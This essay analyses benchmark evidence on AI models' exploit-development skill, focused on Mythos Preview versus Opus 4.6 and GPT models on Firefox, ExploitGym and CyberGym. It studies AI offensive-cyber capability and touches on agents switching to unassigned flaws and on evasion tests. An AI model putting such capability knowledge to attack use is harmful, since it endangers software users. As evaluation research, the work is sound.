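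| Credit for partial control | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 72.4% | 90 | 72 points |
| One-tenth | 2.2% | 73.6% | 33 | 71 points |
| Half | 8.0% | 78.2% | 10 | 70 points |
| Full | 15.2% | 84.0% | 5.5 | 69 points |

Giving half credit for partial progress, as Anthropic's own scale does, cuts the ratio from 90 to 10. The difference in percentage points hardly changes, because Opus 4.6 made no recorded progress in 85 per cent of its attempts. All-or-nothing scoring therefore exaggerates the jump a good deal as a ratio, but very little in percentage points. Graded scoring doesn't remove the jump under any of these weights. Mythos Preview was also far ahead on ExploitBench, both at the intermediate stages and in finished exploits.

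Counting partial control as half of a full exploit is also an arbitrary choice, and the table shows that the choice of weight alone moves the ratio from 33 to 5.5.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about both the mathematical form of a score and what the score means for actual mastery of a task. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. Likewise, an exploit that stops short of running code gives an attacker little. The pass/fail score is usually the right one for judging what a model could do to a browser today, even though it rises abruptly.

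However, partial exploits have some value to attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled person could complete an agent's unfinished attempt. For that person, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was smaller than the pass/fail scores suggest, because the older model could already do some of the work.

Forecasters need a different score from people assessing present danger. For predicting how models will scale, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend either continuous measures or far more test questions. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei says emergence matters partly because it is hard to predict. A graded score helps forecasters only if it predicts the finished result, and nobody has yet shown how well one model's partial control of Firefox predicts the next model's full exploits.

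### Tests that were too hard for older models

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak models all score zero, even if some are better than others. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance of failing all of 100 attempts.

Rearranged, the formula gives the highest true success rate that would still produce *n* straight failures one time in twenty. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. It is 26 per cent for 10 attempts, 3 per cent for 100 and 1.2 per cent for 250.

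On Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, every model except Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts. Any one of those models might have had a true success rate of 20 per cent, since a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in nine. It is unlikely that all of them had a rate that high, but scores of zero can't show whether the later models were getting closer to succeeding.

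The Firefox test, with 250 attempts, is much better in this respect. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at exploit development as "near-0%", and the model succeeded only twice in the test, which supports that description. But 250 attempts are still too few to distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a million, although the first model's success rate is a thousand times higher. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from a model with a true rate of 0.005 per cent, a tester would need about 60,000 attempts. These would cost about $1.3 million at the rate of roughly $22 per attempt for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

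Floor effects make a jump look more sudden than it was because they hide earlier improvement. They don't explain the size of this jump, since Mythos Preview's 72.4 per cent is far above the floor and better measurement could change Opus 4.6's score by only a percentage point or two.

### Tests that were too easy for the newer ones

A ceiling effect can hide a jump. Anthropic ran four models on 35 of Cybench's 40 puzzles. *Section 3*, the outside summary of the system card, reports that Opus 4.5 solved 89 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96 per cent, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are the two models at the centre of the April jump, but on Cybench alone they would look equally good at security work.

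CyberGym scores rose steadily, from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 67 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 83 per cent for Mythos Preview, a gain of 16 points each time. The second gain may be smaller. Epoch AI uses 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, following a note in the system card for Opus 4.7, which would put Mythos Preview only nine points ahead.

The highest realistic score on CyberGym is also uncertain. Epoch AI set it at 95 per cent but suspects this is too high, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the flaw described. Leading models can crash the program in some way more than 95 per cent of the time, so many of the marks they lose are for triggering the wrong flaw. A model that got better at causing crashes would therefore gain little.

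The ceiling on test scores had limited what benchmarks could measure for some time. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, a July article by Constantin (2026), cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin. Slater said the company's agents had beaten every public security benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless.

A test can show a large gain only when the models' scores fall in the middle of its range. Suppose a new model multiplies the odds of success by 20 on every task. Its score would rise from 95 to 99.7 per cent on an easy test, from 0.1 to 2 per cent on a very hard one, and from 18 to 82 per cent on a medium one. Testers would report the same improvement as no progress, slight progress or a breakthrough, depending on which test they used.

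Ceiling effects understate the jump, but they can also lead to exaggeration later, when testers replace an old test with a harder one and naturally choose tasks that current models fail. Anthropic turned its Firefox experiment into a benchmark after Opus 4.6 had almost always failed at it, so that model's score was bound to be near zero. Any successor able to do the task at all would then show a large gain, while people stopped discussing the tests on which both models did well.

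### Two flaws behind most of the Firefox score

A test can include many attempts but few distinct tasks. For example, almost all of Mythos Preview's successful Firefox runs relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from.

Anthropic then repeated the test without crashes from those two flaws. *Section 3* gives the values in its charts:

| Model | Any success, all flaws | Any success, two flaws removed | Full exploit, all flaws | Full exploit, two flaws removed |
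|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 85.2% | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% | 0.8% | not given |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% | about 0% | not given |

Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent when two flaws were removed from the test and the software was otherwise unchanged. If Opus 4.6 had not found those two flaws, Anthropic's headline figure in April might have been 4 per cent, and far fewer people would have called the result a leap.

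Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85 per cent of attempts, compared with 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. With half credit for partial control, Mythos Preview would score about 45 per cent on the reduced test and Opus 4.6 between 4 and 8 per cent. Here pass/fail scoring hides most of the jump and graded scoring shows it. Schaeffer and colleagues found the reverse for arithmetic. Pass/fail scoring exaggerates a gain when the pass mark lies between the two models' abilities, and hides it when the pass mark is above both.

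The concentration on two flaws is partly a sign of skill, because the task includes working out which crashes are worth pursuing, and the model picked the best two almost every time. An attacker needs only one good flaw. But the 181 successes provide almost no evidence about breadth, because Mythos Preview used only four distinct flaws in all. With so few, adding or removing one easy flaw can change the result completely, and running the same flaws more often doesn't fix that.

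Tests with more flaws measure breadth better, and Mythos Preview's advantage on them is smaller. It exploited eight times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 in Xiao and colleagues' experiment on Firefox patches, and about ten times as many on ExploitGym. Concentration therefore inflated the Firefox ratio of 90 by roughly a factor of ten as a measure of how much software the new model could attack.

### Flags won through a different flaw

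On ExploitGym, a flag counts as a success only if the agent used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags and got credit for 157, while GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 and got credit for 120. The two models therefore broke into 69 and 90 programs, respectively, by routes the testers had not intended.

Wang and colleagues read some of these runs and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for new ones, either by reading the source code or, a few times, by feeding the program many odd inputs. An agent may also have already known about a different flaw in that old version of the software.

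The rule affects the two companies' results in opposite ways. Opus 4.6 got credit for 42 per cent of its flags and Mythos Preview for 69 per cent, so Anthropic's count rose about tenfold with the rule (from 15 to 157) and about sixfold without it (from 36 to 226). GPT-5.4 got credit for 83 per cent and GPT-5.5 for 57 per cent, so OpenAI's count roughly doubled with the rule (from 54 to 120) and roughly tripled without it (from 65 to 210). The rule therefore exaggerates the contrast between a sudden jump at Anthropic and steadier progress at OpenAI. It also widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8 per cent to 31 per cent.

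A maintainer who wants to know whether a particular flaw is dangerous needs the strict count, but the looser count is more relevant to an attacker, who can use any flaw that gets them into the program. Wang and colleagues chose the strict count partly to keep the comparison controlled, since every agent faces the same flaw.

### Exploits with the defences back on

Most of the ExploitGym successes failed when Wang and colleagues reran them with standard defences on. The table shows how many each model repeated, by type of software.

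| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 repeated none of their 23 successes between them.

Switching the defences off exaggerates how many exploits the new models could use in practice. With the defences on, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 142 flaws to 45. But testing without defences also understates the new models' relative advantage. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without defences and 2.1 times as many with them. GPT-5.5 had about twice as many as GPT-5.4 without defences and seven times as many with them.

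Opus 4.6's zero is another floor effect, because it had only 15 successes to repeat. Its true chance of repeating a success could be as high as 18 per cent. It was probably below Mythos Preview's 29 per cent, since a model with that chance would fail all 15 less than 1 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview's exploits were more likely to survive the defences, and the gain was greatest in V8, where it repeated 45 per cent of its successes and GPT-5.5 repeated only 11 per cent.

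The procedure also undercounts successes with the defences on. Wang and colleagues tested a model against the defences only on flaws it had already exploited without them, even though an earlier failure might have been bad luck. Suppose a model can exploit a certain flaw half the time without defences and 30 per cent of the time with them. It gets credit only if it succeeds in both runs, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The undercount is probably worse for weaker models, which succeed less reliably in the first run, so it may slightly exaggerate the gap between them and stronger models.

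In one case, with the defences off, GPT-5.4 built a complete exploit from a five-line input that crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and did no visible harm to the ordinary one. When Wang and colleagues restored the defences, the exploit could no longer run code. On such a flaw, a pass/fail test would give GPT-5.4 the same score as Mythos Preview if the defences were off, but a total failure if they were on.

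### Solutions the model may have seen before

A model could also succeed because its training data contained an exploit for the flaw being tested. This would exaggerate a jump if the newer model was trained on more recent data, by which time more exploits had become public. On an old test whose solutions have been online for years, it could instead hide the differences between models by raising all their scores towards the maximum.

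Wang and colleagues took several precautions against copied solutions. The agents could download standard software packages and the tools for building V8, but a filter blocked the rest of the internet, so they couldn't look up a solution during the attempt. The flag is new each time, so a model can't recite it from memory. The AI judges also reject exploits that reproduce a known public one. For most of the flaws, no complete exploit seems to be widely available, which makes it harder for testers to know whether a flaw is exploitable at all but leaves a model little to memorise.

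The Linux kernel tasks are the most exposed to memorisation. Some come from kernelCTF, a Google programme in which researchers submit working exploits with detailed explanations. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from the descriptions they gave the agents, but a model may still have seen them in training. GPT-5.5's rise from 1 kernel exploit to 22 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of new skill than the same rise would be in V8. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the judges look for copied exploits and GPT-5.4 may have seen many of the same submissions.

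The surest protection against memorisation is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. The V8 input that GPT-5.4 started from dates from October 2025, after that model's cutoff, so the model can't have learned the exploit from earlier reports of the flaw. Anthropic's Firefox test has similar protection, because Opus 4.6 discovered the crashes itself shortly before Anthropic built the test. Anthropic doesn't state in the system card or its public posts when Mythos Preview's training data ends, but outsiders had little time to publish exploits for those flaws. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for the largest single jump, though it may have helped with some of the older flaws in the public benchmarks.

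## Whether the change was general or specific to security

Changing how exploits are scored shrinks Mythos Preview's lead but doesn't remove it, so something in the model itself must have changed. Anthropic may have trained it on security work, or improved a broad set of skills that exploit development also requires. The difference matters for forecasting because, if general improvement is enough, any company that builds a strong enough coding model will also have built one that is good at developing exploits, even if it didn't intend to.

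### What the developers disclose

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" these abilities and that the abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

The word "explicitly" rules out a programme designed to teach exploit development. The model's coding exercises could still have included a few security puzzles, and the text it learned from could have included published exploits.

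Outsiders can't check whether the change was general or specific to security. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists only broad kinds of data: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't give the model's size, the computing power used, or a list of training tasks.

Anthropic interviewed the staff involved to find out why its index of general capability began rising faster at Mythos Preview. It traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, made with little help from AI. It did not publish the details, but it told outside reviewers more. A better general training method could improve many skills in a single release, which would fit the explanation by Carlini and colleagues. But Anthropic doesn't say that these advances produced the security results.

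OpenAI also says little about whether it trained its models on security tasks. The training section of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes broad sources of data and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and here teaches it to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The section doesn't mention security tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits years of work on several stages of training. Its post on the model's cyber risks explains how OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful security requests, but not whether Astra practised writing exploits.

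Outsiders don't have the training records, so they have to infer the cause from which abilities improved. If Anthropic had trained mainly for security, security scores should have risen much more than scores on other demanding work. If general reliability had passed a threshold, performance should have improved on long tasks of every kind. Within security, it should then have improved more on developing exploits than on finding flaws, because developing an exploit takes more steps that depend on each other.

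### Gains outside security

Anthropic tested the same two models on many tasks unrelated to security. The table compares some of those results with ExploitGym. The last two columns show how many times higher Mythos Preview's odds of success were. Odds are a fairer comparison than percentage points when a score is already close to 100.

| Test | Kind of task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Mythos Preview | Odds gain over Opus 4.6 | Odds gain over GPT-5.4 |
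|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 53.4% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 65.4% | 75.1% | 82.0% | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 72.7% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| GraphWalks | Tracing links through a very long text | 38.7% | 21.4% | 80.0% | 6.3 times | 15 times |
| US maths olympiad, 2026 | Written proofs | 42.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 55 times | 2.1 times |
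| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions | 40.0% | 39.8% | 56.8% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| ExploitGym | Exploit development | 1.7% | 6.0% | 17.5% | 12 times | 3.3 times |

Mythos Preview clearly improved at much more than security. Still, its odds of completing an exploit were twelve times those of Opus 4.6, while its odds of repairing software were about three times as high. Taken alone, that difference would be a reason to suspect special training in security.

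Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.4 weakens the suspicion that the change was specific to security. Its gain over GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym was a little over threefold, not far above its gain on SWE-bench Pro. So part of the twelvefold rise was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The same thing happened on the maths olympiad, where Mythos Preview scored far higher than Opus 4.6 but only slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

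The Terminal-Bench scores probably understate Mythos Preview's gain over GPT-5.4, because OpenAI used a specialised scaffold and the time limits are tight. When Anthropic reran the test with corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, Mythos Preview scored 92.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3 per cent. Mythos Preview's odds of success were therefore nearly four times GPT-5.4's, a slightly larger gain than on ExploitGym.

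Exploits that work against standard defences are harder to explain this way. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 produced three and Mythos Preview produced 45, about a 16-fold increase in the odds of success. Three is too few for a precise ratio, but ordinary coding showed no comparable gain. Security training could explain the jump, but so could general improvement, since each defence adds work to an already long chain of steps.

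Long tasks tended to gain more than short ones, but the pattern was weak. Each question on GPQA Diamond needs only one short answer, and the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.6. Scores on it are above 90 per cent, which leaves little room to improve, and comparing odds doesn't correct for questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a better comparison because its questions also have short answers but its scores are far from the maximum. The odds doubled on that test, a smaller increase than on SWE-bench Pro or Terminal-Bench.

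Length evidently isn't the only thing that determines how much a task benefits. An OSWorld task can take up to 100 actions, yet the odds of success rose only 1.5 times. Questions about scientific charts are short, but on one set of them, without tools, the score rose from 61.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 86.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, nearly a fourfold gain in odds.

A score near its ceiling can also hide a gain in efficiency. On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7 per cent, but Mythos Preview used about a fifth as many tokens.

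Memorised answers don't explain the coding gains. Anthropic had an AI auditor estimate the probability that each SWE-bench solution was memorised, then removed the problems with suspect solutions. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of each test and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 percentage points. The maths olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised those answers either.

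### How closely exploit skill follows coding skill

If exploit development depends on general coding ability, models that are better at one should be better at the other, and this holds among Anthropic's models. R&D World (2026) lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8, 77.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 80.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The three models rank in the same order on the Firefox test.

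The gaps between the models are also similar on the two tests. Measured in log-odds, Opus 4.8 was about 60 per cent of the way from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, and about 55 per cent of the way on Firefox if it scored around 16 per cent there. That Firefox score is an estimate, and four models are very few, but a security programme for the Mythos line alone would have left Opus 4.8 much further behind on Firefox than on coding.

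Models with similar scores on SWE-bench Pro or GPQA Diamond can differ widely in how many flaws they exploit, so neither test measures exploit-writing ability well. GPT-5.4 scored 57.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6, yet GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many ExploitGym flaws. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond but exploited 12 flaws, compared with Mythos Preview's 157.

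Opus 4.8 was much better than GPT-5.5 at software repair but seems to have been worse at long attacks. In CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.5 in 26 per cent. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because Irregular, which had earlier vouched for such comparisons, later stated in a note in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* that each lab's scores come from different tasks.

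GPT-5.5's progress may have come from persistence. OpenAI attributes the model's higher pass rate on its simulated networks to "persistence at exploitation", and says the model checks its work and keeps going until it finishes. That general habit is close to what Carlini and colleagues call autonomy, and it may help more with a long attack than with a typical software repair. In Irregular's tests, success on CyScenarioBench rose from 9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.5, which either persistence or extra security training could explain equally well.

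General improvement didn't raise every security skill. In Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-5.5 succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did no better. Yet in Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, success rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 had solved every evasion task at least once, so the lack of progress wasn't because the remaining tasks were impossible. Either evasion depends on something that general training doesn't improve, or OpenAI's training favoured other skills.

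### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them, partly because no public benchmark for finding flaws is hard enough for the best models. The closest substitute is Anthropic's internal crash test, which also scores exploitation. In the April figures from that test, cases where models took full control of a program rose far more than minor crashes did. In later figures, Mythos Preview caused some kind of crash in 76.7 per cent of cases, compared with 61.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

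Records of published flaws suggest a much larger change. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Publication lags behind discovery, so Epoch AI expected further increases.

However, much of that rise may come from spending, since Anthropic's free credits and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak paid for far more searching. Spending matters a great deal in this kind of work. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they could not know in advance which run it would be.

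Repeated searching can hide differences between models. Suppose an older model finds a certain flaw in 1 per cent of runs and a newer one finds it in 3 per cent. After a thousand runs, both will almost certainly have found it. But an exploit works only if every stage succeeds in the same attempt. The same general improvement could therefore produce a sharp rise in exploits while hardly changing the list of flaws that a well-funded search finds.

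The increase in good reports also began before Mythos Preview came out. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In January 2026, his team announced that it would stop paying rewards for reported flaws because worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed the team. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the reports became more numerous and better from March. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 11 April 2026 that they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

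### Could small models find the same flaws?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model, not in the model itself. (AISLE builds such systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion.)

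Critics replied that Fort had removed most of the difficulty. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models received hints and were told where to look. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compares their task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

A follow-up test supports the critics. Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code before and after the fix, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code, they also reported a flaw. If one function in a thousand contained such a flaw, a tool that wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others would raise more than 650 false alarms for each real discovery. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because fixed code still looks much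 like the flawed version, but checking the alarms would still take a lot of work.

Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. In a reply on the essay's LessWrong page, Fort argues that critics confuse these small tests with AISLE's full system, which has a record of finding flaws in real software. AISLE reports finding more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort adds that the company found three more FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished its own search.

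That record is good evidence that AI could find serious flaws before April. It doesn't show much about what small models can do, because AISLE's system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, along with software built by security experts.

Fort and Anthropic largely agree about exploitation. The small models could discuss ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. But when Fort described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none found the same solution, and Fort didn't test the alternatives they proposed. Fort thinks this inventive engineering really sets Mythos Preview apart from the small models, though giving them tools would probably narrow the gap.

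### What happened at curl

Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access ran Mythos Preview on curl's code in May, and the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one and rated it low in severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Curl is a hard test because people and programs have already searched its code thoroughly. AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

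Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that it was much better than earlier tools at finding flaws. But he acknowledged that the model might do better on other software, and that earlier tools had an easier job because they came first.

Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that older AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. But curl still had many flaws. A later release fixed 18, one of them 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes these fixes to a community effort that followed the Mythos Preview scan. Another release, due in October, was to fix 22 more, including one that Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, considered rather significant. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published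 in its history up to May.

One scan had therefore missed most of the flaws. This supports Stenberg's scepticism about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, but not the idea that none were left to find. It also shows how much results can depend on the amount of searching. A fair test of discovery would have Mythos Preview and an older model search the same fresh code with the same budget, and nobody has published such a comparison.

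Epoch AI replies to the sceptics that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mainly in telling real dangers from false ones. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. Stenberg and Cloudflare both noticed few false alarms, although Stenberg was referring to the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the report, not the five claimed vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 cases.

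Anthropic's results at curl were less impressive on this point. In November, its free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The service was good at spotting real defects but much too quick to call them security flaws. (Stenberg doesn't know which model it uses, and the team had recently become stricter about what counts.)

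### Why the contrast doesn't settle the cause

The threshold account predicts a larger gain in exploitation than in discovery. OpenAI saw the same imbalance in GPT-5.5, which could search hardened software for days and produce promising crashes but never a complete exploit. OpenAI said the limit was "exploit development judgment", such as choosing which leads to pursue and turning crashes into controlled primitives, rather than the breadth of the model's search.

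Training a model specifically on exploits could produce the same contrast. The closest thing to a test of this is GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* says the first version was trained mainly to refuse less often, not to be more capable. An updated version then scored higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* reports a rise from 25.95 to 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym and from 81.8 to 85.6 per cent on CyberGym. These gains multiplied the odds of success by about 1.9 for exploits and 1.3 for crashes.

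If OpenAI achieved this with extra security training, such training also helps exploitation more than crash reproduction. But fewer refusals may account for part of the gain, and OpenAI's set-up clearly differed from that of Wang and colleagues, who measured GPT-5.5 at 13.4 per cent on ExploitGym. The large gains of Anthropic's model in ordinary coding and mathematics are therefore better evidence against targeted training as the main cause there than the contrast between finding and exploiting flaws is.
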